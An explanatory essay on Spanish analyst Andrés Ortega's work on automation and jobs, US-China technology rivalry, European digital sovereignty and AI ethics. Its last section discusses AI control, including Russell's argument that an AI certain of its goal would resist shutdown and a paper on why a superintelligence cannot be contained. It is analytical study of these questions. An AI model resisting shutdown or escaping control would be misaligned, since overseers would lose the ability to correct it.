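# Andrés Ortega on artificial intelligence: work, great-power rivalry and European technological sovereignty

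## From foreign correspondent to a book on robots, up to 2019

Andrés Ortega Klein (born Madrid, 1954) is a Spanish journalist, political analyst and novelist. Since the mid-2010s, much of his work has dealt with robots and artificial intelligence, which he treats more as a matter of jobs, power and politics than of engineering. His 2016 book *La imparable marcha de los robots* ("The Unstoppable March of the Robots") is about what automation would do to work and workers. He later wrote about the technological rivalry between the United States and China, Europe's dependence on both, and who will set the rules for AI.

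### Journalism, government and Elcano

Ortega is a grandson of the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, and his father, José Ortega Spottorno, founded El País, the daily newspaper where Ortega later worked. He first tried civil engineering but gave it up, according to an interview in the Peruvian newspaper Perú21 (Palacios, 2019). He then studied political science at the Complutense University of Madrid and took a master's degree in international relations at the London School of Economics in 1979.

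At El País, he was a correspondent in London and Brussels, a columnist and an editorial writer, but his published biographies give no years for these posts. According to *Andrés Ortega*, the Elcano Royal Institute's biographical page, he advised the foreign minister in 1989 and twice headed the Department of Analysis and Studies in the Spanish prime minister's office, from 1994 to 1996 and from 2008 to 2011. He directed the Spanish edition of the magazine Foreign Policy from 2004 to 2008, according to *Andrés Ortega*, his author page at the online magazine The Globalist. The same page lists him as director of the Observatorio de las Ideas, a publication that collects new ideas, but gives no starting year.

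His best-known affiliation is with the Elcano Royal Institute (Real Instituto Elcano), a Madrid think tank for international and strategic affairs. It is a private foundation established in 2001, with the king of Spain as honorary president of its board, according to its *Memoria 2025* (2026). In 2025 it had more than fifty researchers and issued 326 publications.

Ortega was a senior research fellow at the Elcano Royal Institute from 2014 to 2022, according to The Globalist, and was in charge of its work on technological transformations and global governance. The robot book and most of what he wrote on technology up to 2019 therefore date from his time there. Elcano now describes him as a former senior research fellow, and he is missing from the staff list in its *Experts*, but Global Solutions Initiative's outdated *Andrés Ortega* still lists him as a current fellow.

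### The argument of the book

Alianza, a Madrid publisher, released Ortega's *La imparable marcha de los robots*, a 288-page book for general readers, in 2016. In a Nueva Revista review, also titled *La imparable marcha de los robots*, Salvador Otamendi Fudio describes the book as an attempt to map the state of robotics and its future direction, based on studies from universities, agencies and think tanks. He calls the upheaval at the centre of the book the *robolución*, a blend of *robot* and *revolución*. In 2018 Ortega curated a robot exhibition for Fundación Telefónica, the Spanish telephone company's foundation, and the introduction to the foundation's visitors' guide, *Nosotros, Robots* (2018), used the word again: "Ha llegado la robolución" ("the robolution has arrived").

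The guide treats a robot as the physical casing of a program that takes decisions, whether or not it has arms and legs. A later article in *AI*, Ortega (2023), counted both machines and programs as robotisation "in a broad sense". The breadth matters because a thesis that includes software for clerical or analytical work concerns nearly everyone who works at a desk, rather than the fairly small part of the workforce affected by factory arms.

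In Otamendi Fudio's account, the book first claims that the wheel, the compass and electricity saved people effort, whereas robotics aims to take over the work. The reviewer concedes that earlier industrial revolutions freed people from some physically exhausting occupations, though never completely. The contrast is still overstated, since plenty of nineteenth-century machines put whole trades out of business. The same review contains a better version of the claim, based on the kind of task. Machines in the first industrial revolution performed simple functions, while the new ones perform complex ones. Some also improve by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score for the result and shifts towards whatever scored well, without anyone having to spell out each step. If that is right, the old reassurance that people can always move up to the work machines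 cannot do becomes weaker, because machines keep becoming able to do more of it.

Nueva Revista reports that Ortega's book also includes an opposing view from Atsushi Yashuda, head of robot policy at Japan's economy ministry, who holds that robots exist to do what people cannot do and are not meant to replace them. Yashuda's job is to promote robots, so he has an interest in saying this. But the exhibition guide gives a real example of a robot designed to work with people, the "cobot", an industrial robot with sensors that make it stop when a human comes too close.

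The book raises more questions about jobs than it answers. Will new occupations replace the repetitive and manual ones that disappear? Will people with little schooling suffer most, or are the middle classes exposed too? Will rich economies, which can afford to adapt, pull away from poorer ones? Otamendi Fudio concludes from the book that these questions have no easy answer and that each new product on the market makes prediction harder.

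*La revolución digital y el futuro del trabajo* (Otero-Iglesias, 2017), an essay for the magazine Letras Libres, quotes Ortega's figures comparing the three largest companies in Detroit, the old capital of the car industry, with the three largest in Silicon Valley a generation later.

| | Detroit, 1990 | Silicon Valley, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $36 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| Revenue | $250 billion | $247 billion |
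| Employees | 1.2 million | 137,000 |

The Silicon Valley firms had almost the same revenue as the Detroit firms, with nearly nine tenths fewer employees. Annual revenue per worker was about $208,000 in Detroit and about $1.8 million in Silicon Valley. The comparison is a striking illustration of how few people the most valuable companies of the new economy need, but it is weak evidence that robots replaced anyone. The two groups of firms are in different industries, the payroll leaves out contractors who assemble hardware elsewhere, and the figures do not show where the million workers who make up the difference went to work.

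Otero-Iglesias, a colleague of Ortega's at Elcano, accepts the figures but draws a milder conclusion from them. He doubts the forecasts, common at the time, that half of all jobs were at risk. He argues that machines take over tasks, and that a job requiring judgement, or many delicate and varied duties, involves more than the tasks a machine can do. He expects judges and carers of the elderly to use machines much more, but not to be replaced by them. In the past, machines destroyed jobs in the short run and created more in the long run, and he leaves open whether that will happen again. He worries about workers with little training, who lose their old jobs to machines and lack the skills needed for the new ones.

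Ortega himself put more emphasis on the middle classes. In early 2016 he was writing a weekly column for the Elcano Royal Institute. A piece of 1 March in the institute's *Global Spectator* described middle classes that were growing fast in emerging economies but were "in free-fall in Europe and the US". Three weeks earlier he had written about rage as the mood of American voters. The book's question about the middle classes therefore seems to be part of a political worry he already had, with automation as one more cause. In the 2023 article he was still describing a "hollowing out of the middle classes", as better-paid and worse-paid work grew at the expense of jobs in between.

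By 2019 he was also putting a number on the losses. He told Palacios that, by the estimates he knew, automation would eliminate 20 to 21 percent of jobs. He added that the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, expected a larger number of new jobs in activities nobody could yet name, which made the forecast hard to check. In 2023 Ortega cited a Forum forecast of 83 million jobs lost and 69 million created over five years, a net loss of 2 percent of the employment it covered. This shift from a net gain to a net loss within four years is a fair reason to prefer the book's caution to the confidence he showed in the interview.

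### Plans, schools and a new social contract

Preparation matters more if nobody can predict the outcome, and the book criticizes the lack of it. According to Nueva Revista, very few countries or companies had a comprehensive plan for the economic, social and moral problems that robots would bring. Spain sold some robot components and instruments but was far behind Japan. Schools were preparing pupils for an economy of the past and ignored newer forms such as the sharing economy. That example is now a little dated, but the general complaint still applies. In 2019 Ortega advised young people to study science, mathematics, technology and engineering, and to expect to learn and relearn for the rest of their lives. He did not think everyone would need to program, because programming was becoming automated.

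Ortega took the problem of retraining seriously enough to call for a temporary pause in automation. In July 2020, with unemployment at record levels during the pandemic, Ortega and Steinberg (2020) proposed in *Por una pausa temporal vinculada al COVID-19 en la automatización* that workers spend the pause training in the new technologies, with money from the recovery funds. The proposal sits oddly with the title of his book, which calls the march of the robots unstoppable, but it suggests that governments might slow automation for a while when workers need time.

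The most contentious proposal in the book is a new social contract. Otamendi Fudio describes it as cooperation between people and machines carried to the point where technology becomes part of us, with a "transhumanist" tinge. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Ortega argued in the 2019 Perú21 interview that if people do not want robots to surpass them in many things, they will have to integrate robots into themselves. Asked what that meant, he described implants linked directly to the machine, so that people would carry the mobile phone inside the brain instead of in a pocket.

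He gives too little support for the step from the first half of that sentence to the second. People who cannot match a machine at a task could also regulate the machine, tax it, or leave the task to it and do something else. Integration would create its own inequality, since implants cost money and some people would get them first. Otero-Iglesias uses "social contract" in the more familiar sense that those who gain from the digital revolution compensate those who lose. He discusses doing this through a universal basic income, shorter working hours, and a wage supplement for people who earn too little. Such compensation is compatible with Ortega's cooperation between humans and machines, and it addresses the question of who pays, which cooperation alone leaves open. In 2023, Ortega himself asked who would finance the welfare state once machines did more of the work.

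### Why Japan

Ortega uses Japan as an example of a country that has thought about living with robots. His claim that it leads in robotics is sound if it means making them. Japan has been the largest manufacturer and exporter of industrial robots for half a century and supplied 45 percent of the world's total in 2022, according to *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month*, published by the robotics society of the engineers' association IEEE. But nearly 80 percent of those robots were exported, and Japan's success in selling robots doesn't show that its people are at ease with them.

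Ortega gave Palacios a cultural explanation for Japan's ease with robots. In Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, things have something like a soul, and so robots do too. In Japanese stories of the 1950s and 1960s, robots helped children and humanity, while in Hollywood films they were usually a threat. So the Japanese welcome machines that will look after the old, while Westerners fear for their jobs.

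Ortega's own research gives reason to doubt how much of this is due to religion. In *Sociedad 5.0* (2019), an Elcano paper he wrote after a trip to Tokyo, he examined the plan for a "super-intelligent society" that the Japanese government launched in 2015 with Keidanren, the employers' federation. The title refers to a fifth society, following those based on hunting, farming, industry and information. In it, sensors gather data from the physical world, AI analyses them, and the results are fed back into robots, self-driving cars and services meant for people of every age and region. Ortega lists practical motives for the plan: fear of falling behind the United States and China, small firms that had not gone digital, an ageing population, a fertility rate of 1.44 children per woman, and a labour shortage so severe that Japan was considering loosening its very strict immigration rules. A country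 short of workers has less reason to fear machines that can do their jobs, and so would welcome robots whatever its religion.

Keidanren also admitted to him that people in Japan, although they accept robots, sometimes dislike the idea of a technology-oriented society, and that they worry about loss of privacy and greater inequality. Officials told him that opinion was divided on how AI would affect employment. These worries and disagreements seem much like those in Europe.

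Ortega valued the Japanese plan for its priorities, since it started from people and social problems, whereas Germany's Industry 4.0 started from the factory. He thought the plan was perhaps too vague to be practical, with no budget of its own and no measurable targets. He still thought Spain should pay attention to it, because Spain was beginning to have the same problems of an older population, few births and an emptying countryside.

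### Readers, visitors and the view from Lima

Otamendi Fudio praised the book's clarity, noting that Ortega explains terms such as "affective computing" and "digital swarm" without complicated definitions, and he considered the quantity of data proof of serious research. His one reservation was about the social contract, which he expected to please some readers and scare others away. Otero-Iglesias similarly thought the book's idea that everyone will become a bit of a cyborg, with the robot as an extension of the body, would excite some people and panic others. Both reviewers were friendly to the book, one of them was a colleague, and neither tested its forecasts rigorously.

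The exhibition took the subject to a wider public. According to Fundación Telefónica's *We Robots*, it showed around fifty robots in Madrid from 5 October 2018 to 3 February 2019, and the exhibits included a full-size reconstruction of Leonardo da Vinci's mechanical knight. It then travelled to Lima, where Ortega gave the Perú21 interview in September 2019.

By then his attention had moved in two directions, one of them the human body. He told Palacios that people had not yet seen what robots would bring, and that the next revolution would come when robotics joined biotechnology, with devices inside the body and genetic improvement of human beings. He said this union was already beginning, though its effects on society were still some way off. The revolution that arrived a few years later was generative AI, which produces text, images and code without needing a body or an implant. He came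 closer to anticipating it when he said in the same conversation that algorithms were starting to offer people desires before they were aware of having them, which he saw as an attack on free will.

Ortega also wrote about China, attributing the worldwide surge in robotics to its entry alongside Japan, South Korea, the United States and Germany as a country that was robotising fast. He now called his field "geotechnology", meaning the effect of technology on relations between states, and he thought the contest between Washington and Beijing to dominate technology was shaping the world. He said the United States would stay ahead in the near future, but that China had the advantage of numbers and had reached a high level in technical education and research. He called China unstoppable, as he had once called the robots.

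## The race between the United States and China, and Europe's place in it, from 2019

Ortega's main study of the US-China rivalry came out of a visiting fellowship at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. CSIS published the first part, *The U.S.-China Race and the Fate of Transatlantic Relations*, on technology, in January 2020. A second part, on trade, defence and diplomacy, followed in April. In July Elcano published both in Spanish as *La carrera entre EEUU y China y el futuro de las relaciones transatlánticas*.

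Ortega argues that countries now need technology to be powerful, and that technology reflects the values of the society that makes it. The United States therefore wants to slow China's progress, but cannot do so without allies. Europe has far more in common with the United States than with China, but it is not a superpower, does not want to join a contest between superpowers, and hopes to keep trading with both.

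### Rivalry and decoupling

Ortega cared what people called this contest because a name tends to influence policy. In a column of 3 September 2019, Elcano Royal Institute's *The US versus China*, he considered several names and argued against "new Cold War". He saw no military balance, opposing blocs or ideological competition between the United States and China like those of the original Cold War, or at least not yet. He suggested "an interdependent rivalry" instead. He seems to have given ideology more weight by October 2020, judging by the title of a column listed in Elcano Royal Institute's *China and the United States*, "Ideology also plays a role in relations with China".

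Ortega also examined the word "decoupling". During the Cold War it had described the distance between the United States and its European allies. Now it meant deliberately separating the supply chains, markets and standards of the United States and China, whose economies had grown together. Ortega worried that if Washington and Beijing built separate technological systems, they might force Europe, Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia to choose between them. He wondered whether this would lead to a new, digital non-aligned movement.

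By early 2020 the United States was already restricting sales of advanced chips and software to Chinese companies. In the CSIS paper Ortega calls the United States "too small" to meet the challenge alone. For example, China could replace American chips only with ones from Taiwan, South Korea or, to a lesser degree, Europe, so an American ban works only if those suppliers join it. He complained that American officials, even the most senior, often left allies out when they talked about China.

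He also warned in the September column that trying to asphyxiate China technologically could backfire by making it self-sufficient "in a relatively short time". Four months later he cited experts who thought China would need at least ten years to close the gap in chips. Export bans would be self-defeating if China could catch up quickly, but a ten-year delay would benefit Washington considerably. Ortega does not say which estimate he believes.

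### Cameras, companies and the state

Ortega's claim that technology carries values is clearest in his treatment of surveillance. He uses the term techno-authoritarianism to describe how authoritarian governments use digital technology to watch, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad. He says China exports it by selling surveillance systems.

As evidence, Ortega cites a figure of at least 75 out of 176 countries using AI for surveillance, from a September 2019 paper by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank. He also says that 64 states used Chinese AI surveillance systems, sometimes developed with help from Western companies, but he gives no separate source for that. If the two counts are comparable, Chinese suppliers were present in more than four fifths of the countries that used AI surveillance.

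That would be a large market share, but it is weak evidence that China is exporting its political system. How a city uses Chinese cameras depends on its own laws and police. Ortega had written in September 2019 that China was not trying to export its political model, which he considered unrepeatable. The two positions are compatible if China sells tools of control to whoever wants them, without asking buyers to copy its institutions. He adds that, according to some experts, China also wants influence abroad, and that motive fits the numbers at least as well as a wish to export its political system.

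Democracies also watch people. London had almost as many surveillance cameras as Beijing, and more per inhabitant, and Edward Snowden's leaks had exposed surveillance in the West in 2013. Ortega distinguishes Chinese from Western surveillance by its purpose and by whether companies must share data with the government. China collects information for political control, while Western companies mostly collect it to make money from consumers. Companies operating in China, including foreign ones, must hand over data when the government demands it, and he says that American and European companies have no such obligation.

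He states the second test too strongly. Later in the same CSIS paper he describes the US Cloud Act, which lets American law enforcement agencies force companies to release customer data held outside the United States, so Washington can compel companies too. His contrast with China still looks right on the two points that matter, how far the power reaches and what a government may do with the data. But Europeans whose data is stored on an American company's servers have more reason to worry than his distinction suggests.

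In October 2019 the US Department of Commerce blacklisted 28 Chinese entities over the repression of Uighur Muslims in Xinjiang, where the authorities had put hundreds of thousands of people in detention camps. Eight of the 28 were AI and facial recognition companies. According to Ortega, this was the first time the Trump administration had based such a measure on human rights, and no other country had done so before. He left open whether the aim was to defend the Uighurs or to hold back Chinese AI, since the eight companies were among the most advanced in the country. It could easily have been both, which is awkward for an alliance built on values because partners who suspect a commercial motive will be slower to follow.

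### Three contests

Ortega picks out three areas in which the rivalry puts Europeans in a difficult position. The first is 5G mobile networks, which he expected driverless cars, connected devices and autonomous weapons to depend on. China was ahead. European operators had bought 4G equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE and were already relying on them for 5G, partly because tight competition left the operators little money to spend. Europe had two manufacturers, Nokia and Ericsson. The United States had no company able to build equivalent hardware, though it was strong in the services that would run on it.

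Washington feared that China could use Huawei's equipment to control or disrupt the networks, and pressed its allies to keep the company out. It threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Britain, whose technicians had found no proof of a hidden "backdoor". Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands were close to limiting Huawei, while Germany preferred security standards that excluded no company by name. Finding no backdoor is only limited reassurance, because a supplier that maintains a network can add a flaw later. An unpublished version of an October 2019 EU risk assessment reportedly listed the possibility that a vendor would deliberately insert concealed hardware or malicious software.

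Ortega quotes an industry analyst who called AI "a two-horse race between China and the US", and adds that Europe is the battleground. According to EU figures, AI investment in 2016 was $15 to 23 billion in the United States, $8 to 12 billion in Asia and $3 to 4 billion in Europe. Europe had the researchers to compete, but its companies adopted AI more slowly and raised less money. China had more data because of its large population and its government's weak respect for privacy.

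China's weak point was chips. It made only 16 percent of the semiconductors it used, and Chinese companies made only half of those; foreign firms' factories in China made the other half. Ortega put American production two to three generations ahead. When Washington banned sales to ZTE, the company came so close to collapse that the Trump administration partly lifted the ban. Ortega doubted that China could catch up simply by copying, because reverse engineering often fails without the know-how of the people who built the original.

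His last area is internet services, including the cloud, where customers rent computing power and storage in someone else's data centres. A few American companies dominated these services, and Chinese ones such as Alibaba and Tencent were spreading through Asia and into Europe. Europe had almost no companies of comparable size. He thought that if it failed to catch up, it would have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. It could compare them on price, but he thought Chinese practice was too far from Western values to leave Europe any political choice.

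### European autonomy and a common agenda

According to Ortega, Europe became alarmed about the race in 2016, when the Chinese group Midea bought the German robot maker Kuka. In April 2019 the EU approved a system for screening foreign investment in strategic companies, though member states kept the final decision. European technology companies complained of a "neocolonial" dependence on American firms and some Chinese ones, and President Macron of France spoke of digital sovereignty. Ortega asked what "European" meant in this context, since much of the actual cooperation was between France and Germany.

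The talk of sovereignty reflected an older and wider aim, strategic autonomy, by which the EU means being able to act on its own in security, trade and technology. Ortega calls it a goal and not yet a reality, and reports that some consider it an illusion. In defence the EU had only a modest fund and a scheme for joint projects, and Washington feared that even these would duplicate NATO. Ortega makes a fair case that Americans should welcome strategic autonomy, since they had long asked Europeans to do more for their own defence. He suggests thinking of it as "strategic responsibility", partly to win over the Baltic and central European members, which were less convinced.

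This kind of autonomy was meant to preserve Europe's alliance with the United States. The EU described China as a partner, a competitor and a "systemic rival", and did not want to cut itself off from the Chinese economy. It shared political values and a military alliance with the United States, and American companies had invested three times as much in the EU as in all of Asia. But Trump had imposed tariffs on the EU and called it a foe, which made it hard for European governments to support him even where they agreed with him about China.

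Ortega's remedy was a common agenda, with eight recommendations in the January paper and thirteen in the July version. The two sides would:

- align their technology rules closely enough to work together, an idea that rests on his view that regulation is itself a form of power;
- study the risks of Chinese telecoms equipment jointly, screen Chinese investments and share intelligence about them;
- stop asking China to dismantle its state-owned companies, which are essential to its system, and try to limit state aid instead;
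- build export controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate sales of arms and of technology with military uses, and leave the stricter rules of the Cold War in the past.

Ortega also wanted Europe to invest much more in the next generation of technology, with help from the American government and American companies. This is the least convincing item on the list. American and European interests aligned on 5G, since the United States had no supplier of its own and Trump administration officials had already suggested funding Nokia and Ericsson. But Europe depends on American companies for the cloud, so Ortega is in effect asking those companies and their government to help set up competitors. He insists that an alliance against China must not come at the expense of Europe's technological development, but does not explain why Washington would agree to that where American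 companies are in the lead.

### An ecosystem for Spain

The European Commission wanted every member state to have an AI strategy by the summer of 2019, and the Spanish government was preparing one. In June, Arteaga and Ortega (2019) argued in *Hacia un ecosistema español de Inteligencia Artificial* that a strategy written by ministries alone would not be a national one. They wanted Spain to have an "ecosystem", a lasting network of public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society that would help write the strategy and then carry it out.

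They thought Spain was good at algorithms, had some competitive specialist research centres and was well placed in telecommunications. It mainly lacked coordination, but also large stores of usable data and the cloud systems and computing power to process them. Researchers had little contact with industry, and their low pay and insecure contracts made it easy for foreign employers to lure them away. Nobody knew the starting point, because the available surveys counted research groups without assessing their quality and gave unreliable figures for companies using AI.

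The ecosystem would bring together four kinds of member:

| Role | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deciders | governments, the European Commission, industry clusters |
| Developers | companies, start-ups, public administrations |
| Holders of knowledge | universities, research and technology centres |
| Facilitators | investors, business and social associations, think tanks |

The first step would be a research hub modelled on the Vector Institute in Toronto. Private companies would pay for a critical mass of top researchers working on industrial competitiveness, and the government would then use its own funding to direct part of the work towards public services. Researchers could earn more without leaving their universities.

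Arteaga and Ortega wanted the push to come from the prime minister's office, perhaps with a new ministry for digital affairs. They placed a high commissioner or similar figure at the top, along with a council of public and private authorities that included seats for civil society. Below these, a management board and a technical agency would turn the council's guidelines into programmes, and a further level would run the hub, the computing centres and a single point of access for users. They also wanted a network without a hierarchy, in which decisions could bypass any member that blocked them. This seems hard to reconcile with a high commissioner backed by the prime minister, and they do not say who would settle a dispute between, for example, a ministry and the companies paying for the hub.

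They set a target of about €200 million a year in public and private money, to be reached within three to five years. They based this on France's promise of €1.5 billion over five years, given that the French economy is twice the size of Spain's. The Commission wanted the EU to spend €20 billion a year on AI research and development. Spain's €200 million would have been 1 percent of that, far below its share of the European economy.

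So it mattered a great deal where Spain spent its money. Spain was too late for the "first wave" of AI, they argued, and should apply the next one to public services and to industries it already had, such as tourism, cars and finance. It should decide which technologies to develop and which to buy. It should join the Franco-German core in Europe and work with American companies, without ruling out China. People from Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica attended the authors' workshop or sent comments, which may have made cooperation with big companies look easier than it is. But a country of Spain's size could hardly have done without that cooperation.

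### How much sovereignty to want

Technological sovereignty is the ability to obtain, build and govern the technologies a country needs without depending on a rival or on a single supplier. The ZTE case is probably the best argument for it, because a foreign government nearly closed a large Chinese company by stopping its supply of parts. Torreblanca, a political scientist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology* (2025) that the great powers regard control of critical technologies as indispensable to their strategic survival. If they are right, a Europe that rents its computing from others has given those suppliers control over part of its future. On this view, Europe should build its own "stack", which includes every layer from chips and data centres up to AI models and applications.

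One argument against making sovereignty the goal is its cost. To build a complete stack, Europe would have to compete in every layer at once, including those where others are years ahead, and take money from the fields where it has a chance. European companies and hospitals might have to use worse tools in the meantime. The goal could also encourage techno-nationalism, which treats technology as a national asset to build at home and deny to rivals. Ortega called a similar idea, economic patriotism, "understandable but dangerous" in the title of a February 2021 column for the Elcano Royal Institute, and linked its return to the protectionism and nationalism that had grown since the pandemic. The danger is greater within the EU, because if each of the 27 countries protected its own national champion, those companies would all stay small.

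His own position falls between the two, although he was gloomy about Europe's record. In July 2021 he titled another column for the Elcano Royal Institute "European digital sovereignty: the EU had it, but did not retain it". The advice to Spain to develop some things and buy others seems the more useful guide. It turns sovereignty into a practical test of whether, at each layer, Europe could find another supplier within a reasonable time if the current one cut it off. Europe probably could for many applications, but in 2020 it could not for the most advanced chips and the largest cloud services, and the case for public spending is strongest there.

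### The race in late 2026

Ortega's ranking of the three powers still held in December 2026, when the strongest public AI models came from three American companies and the best freely downloadable ones came from China, some months behind, leaving Europe third. The partial separation he expected has also happened. IEEE (2026), a March analysis from the Spanish defence ministry's institute for strategic studies, describes selective decoupling and a drift into technological blocs, with private companies supplying infrastructure that states need for their security.

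Ortega did not foresee that American companies would come to rely on Chinese AI. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published by The Record in November 2026, covered a report by the Republican chairs of two committees of the House of Representatives. It named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies that had adopted Chinese open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, so anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines. The companies chose the Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good.

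A downloaded model creates a different kind of dependence from the ones Ortega described. It can run without sending data to China, and its maker cannot switch it off, so his worry about companies that must obey Beijing matters less. The worry about values matters more, because whoever trained the model shaped its answers and might have deliberately planted flaws in it. Downloaded models also give Europe an opportunity, since a country without a leading laboratory can run a capable model on its own servers, though it will depend on someone else for the next version.

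The other dispute is about copying. In September 2026, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), a US official said Washington considered this the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the United States could widen its lead again by guarding access to its models. If distillation is only one factor, China would stay close anyway, which would support Ortega's warning about self-sufficiency more than his doubts about copying. Either way, the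 episode fits his phrase "interdependent rivalry", because Chinese developers learn from American models and American companies build on Chinese ones.

The House chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Both are national remedies of the kind Ortega thought too small for the problem. The chairs also warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years. European operators were in the same position with Huawei in 2020, having bought cheap equipment that worked well and would have been very expensive to replace.

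## Who writes the rules: AI ethics and regulation, 2020 to 2026

In January 2020, the month his study of the US-China race appeared in Washington, Ortega published a second paper, *Geopolítica de la ética en Inteligencia Artificial*, at Elcano (Ortega Klein, 2020). He noted that governments, companies and professional bodies had issued nearly 90 sets of ethical principles for AI by early 2019, and that these largely agreed with one another. But principles are easy to sign, and he expected conflicts of culture, values and control to surface once somebody had to turn the principles into laws and software.

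### Six principles, read three ways

Ortega finds six recurring ideas. AI should put humans at the centre, be trustworthy, respect human autonomy, avoid doing harm, treat people fairly so that "nobody is left behind", and be explainable, meaning that someone can say why a system did what it did. Hardly anyone would object to these. Ortega quotes Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who complained that such declarations were vague and avoided the conflicts within concepts like fairness and privacy. For example, one person may consider a lending algorithm fair if it applies the same test to every applicant, while another may want similar results for every group.

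In Ortega's summary, the United States approaches AI through risk, the EU through privacy and the precautionary principle (acting against a danger before it is fully proven), and China through state surveillance, without privacy. The official texts are worded much more alike than this suggests. In its initiative of February 2019, the Trump administration wanted AI to reflect "American values", including freedom, the rule of law, privacy and respect for intellectual property. The EU's guidelines required AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and spelled this out in seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability before auditors. Under the Beijing principles, which a state-backed academy drew up in 2019 with universities and companies such as Baidu and Alibaba, developers should "sufficiently" respect privacy, dignity, freedom and human rights, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

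The one-line summary is rough, especially for the United States. Little in Ortega's account of the American text centres on risk, whereas the following year the EU proposed a law built around levels of risk.

Ortega explains China's approach in both cultural and political terms. For the cultural explanation, he cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who calls the approach "techno-utilitarian" because it puts the greatest good of the greatest number ahead of individual rights, and who thinks Chinese consumers worry less about privacy. He also includes the view of Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher who denies that Western traditions have a monopoly on ethics and points to the Confucian idea that a ruler is responsible for the people's welfare. For the political explanation, Ortega describes China as a digital surveillance state with a totalitarian ideology. He never says how much each explains. The political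 explanation deserves more weight, because people's acceptance of surveillance reveals little about their values when they cannot safely object to it.

### One promise of privacy, four practices

In June 2019 the ministers of the G20, the group of the largest economies, adopted AI principles at a meeting in Japan, and their leaders endorsed them soon afterwards. The text drew on principles that 42 countries had signed a month earlier at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia joined the democracies in signing the G20 version, which includes privacy among its human-centred values.

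Suppose a supermarket chain installs cameras that recognise its customers' faces, as Lee describes for Chinese shopping trolleys. In the EU the chain would have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law in force since 2018, which gives customers rights over their data. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, as Torreblanca points out, so the limits on the chain would depend much more on the individual state and the company's own terms. A Chinese chain could follow the Beijing principles and ask for informed consent, but the government would still want the data for political control. Russia's AI strategy of October 2019 requires data to be stored inside the country and gives public authorities priority access to it. All four governments could say that they respect privacy, but they disagree about whom customers need protection from, and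 in China and Russia customers have little protection from the state.

Ortega (2021), in *Hacia un régimen europeo de control de la Inteligencia Artificial*, calls the American arrangement "surveillance capitalism", in which a few companies hold the data, the Chinese one the "surveillance state", and the European one "humanist". He adds a fourth group of democracies, such as Britain, Japan and Australia, that share Europe's worries but lack its bargaining power, and a fifth for everyone else, with little power over markets or rules. The names flatter Europe, because "humanist" is a term it would choose for itself, while the other two are terms their critics use. In the same paper, Ortega is less flattering about the EU's draft law, which he found exempted military AI and left many exceptions for the police.

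### Why he preferred the engineers

Ortega rates *Ethically Aligned Design* highest among the proposals, calling it "perhaps the most complete". It came from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association unrelated to the Spanish defence institute with the same initials, and several hundred people from six continents contributed to it. Ortega liked it because it went beyond principles to propose 14 technical standards and bodies that would certify products, and because it was one of the few proposals to take cultural differences seriously.

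It also describes how to put values into a machine. Designers first identify the norms of the community where the system will work, then express those norms in a form the system can compute, and finally test whether its behaviour conforms to them. A care robot in Osaka might then follow different rules from one in Seville about, say, when to tell the family that a patient has refused medicine.

The IEEE also wants AI to respect universal human rights, which may conflict with a community's norms. Ortega does not ask who would certify a product in a country whose government sides with the local norm. He does mention studies in which codes of ethics had little effect on software engineers' daily decisions. Standards have a better chance than codes because a buyer or a court can require a certificate, but they depend on someone with authority doing so.

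### Keeping machines under control

Ortega starts his discussion of control with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which date from 1942. A robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm; it must obey humans unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Asimov later added a law against harming humanity as a whole. Ortega calls these simple answers to very complex problems, and notes that Asimov's own stories explored how they could go wrong. The laws work only if programmers can build them in and the machine never gets round them. They are also written in human language, so programmers must first decide what counts as "harm", which is most of the difficulty.

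He then turns to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's three rules for "provably beneficial" AI. The robot's only goal is to realise human values as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is its best source of information about them. Ortega lists the rules without explaining why the uncertainty helps. A robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. If it is uncertain, it has a reason to let them, because someone reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misunderstood what people want.

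The problem with cameras also affects Russell's third rule. People click "accept" without reading and walk past cameras they dislike, so a machine that learned from their behaviour could infer that they do not care about privacy. It would have to allow for habit, ignorance and fear, which differ from country to country.

Ortega doubts that rules like Asimov's would be enough for a superintelligence, an AI more capable than the most brilliant humans. He cites "Superintelligence cannot be contained", a paper by Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrián and other researchers, for its warning that such machines might command huge resources for ends that people could neither understand nor control. The paper's argument, drawn from the theory of computation, is that containing a superintelligence with certainty would require a procedure that could tell whether running any given program would harm people.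 Such a procedure could also be used to tell whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. The result is narrower than the title suggests, because it rules out only a perfect test for every possible program. Engineers could still prove that a particular, limited system is safe, or make a dangerous one much less likely to escape.

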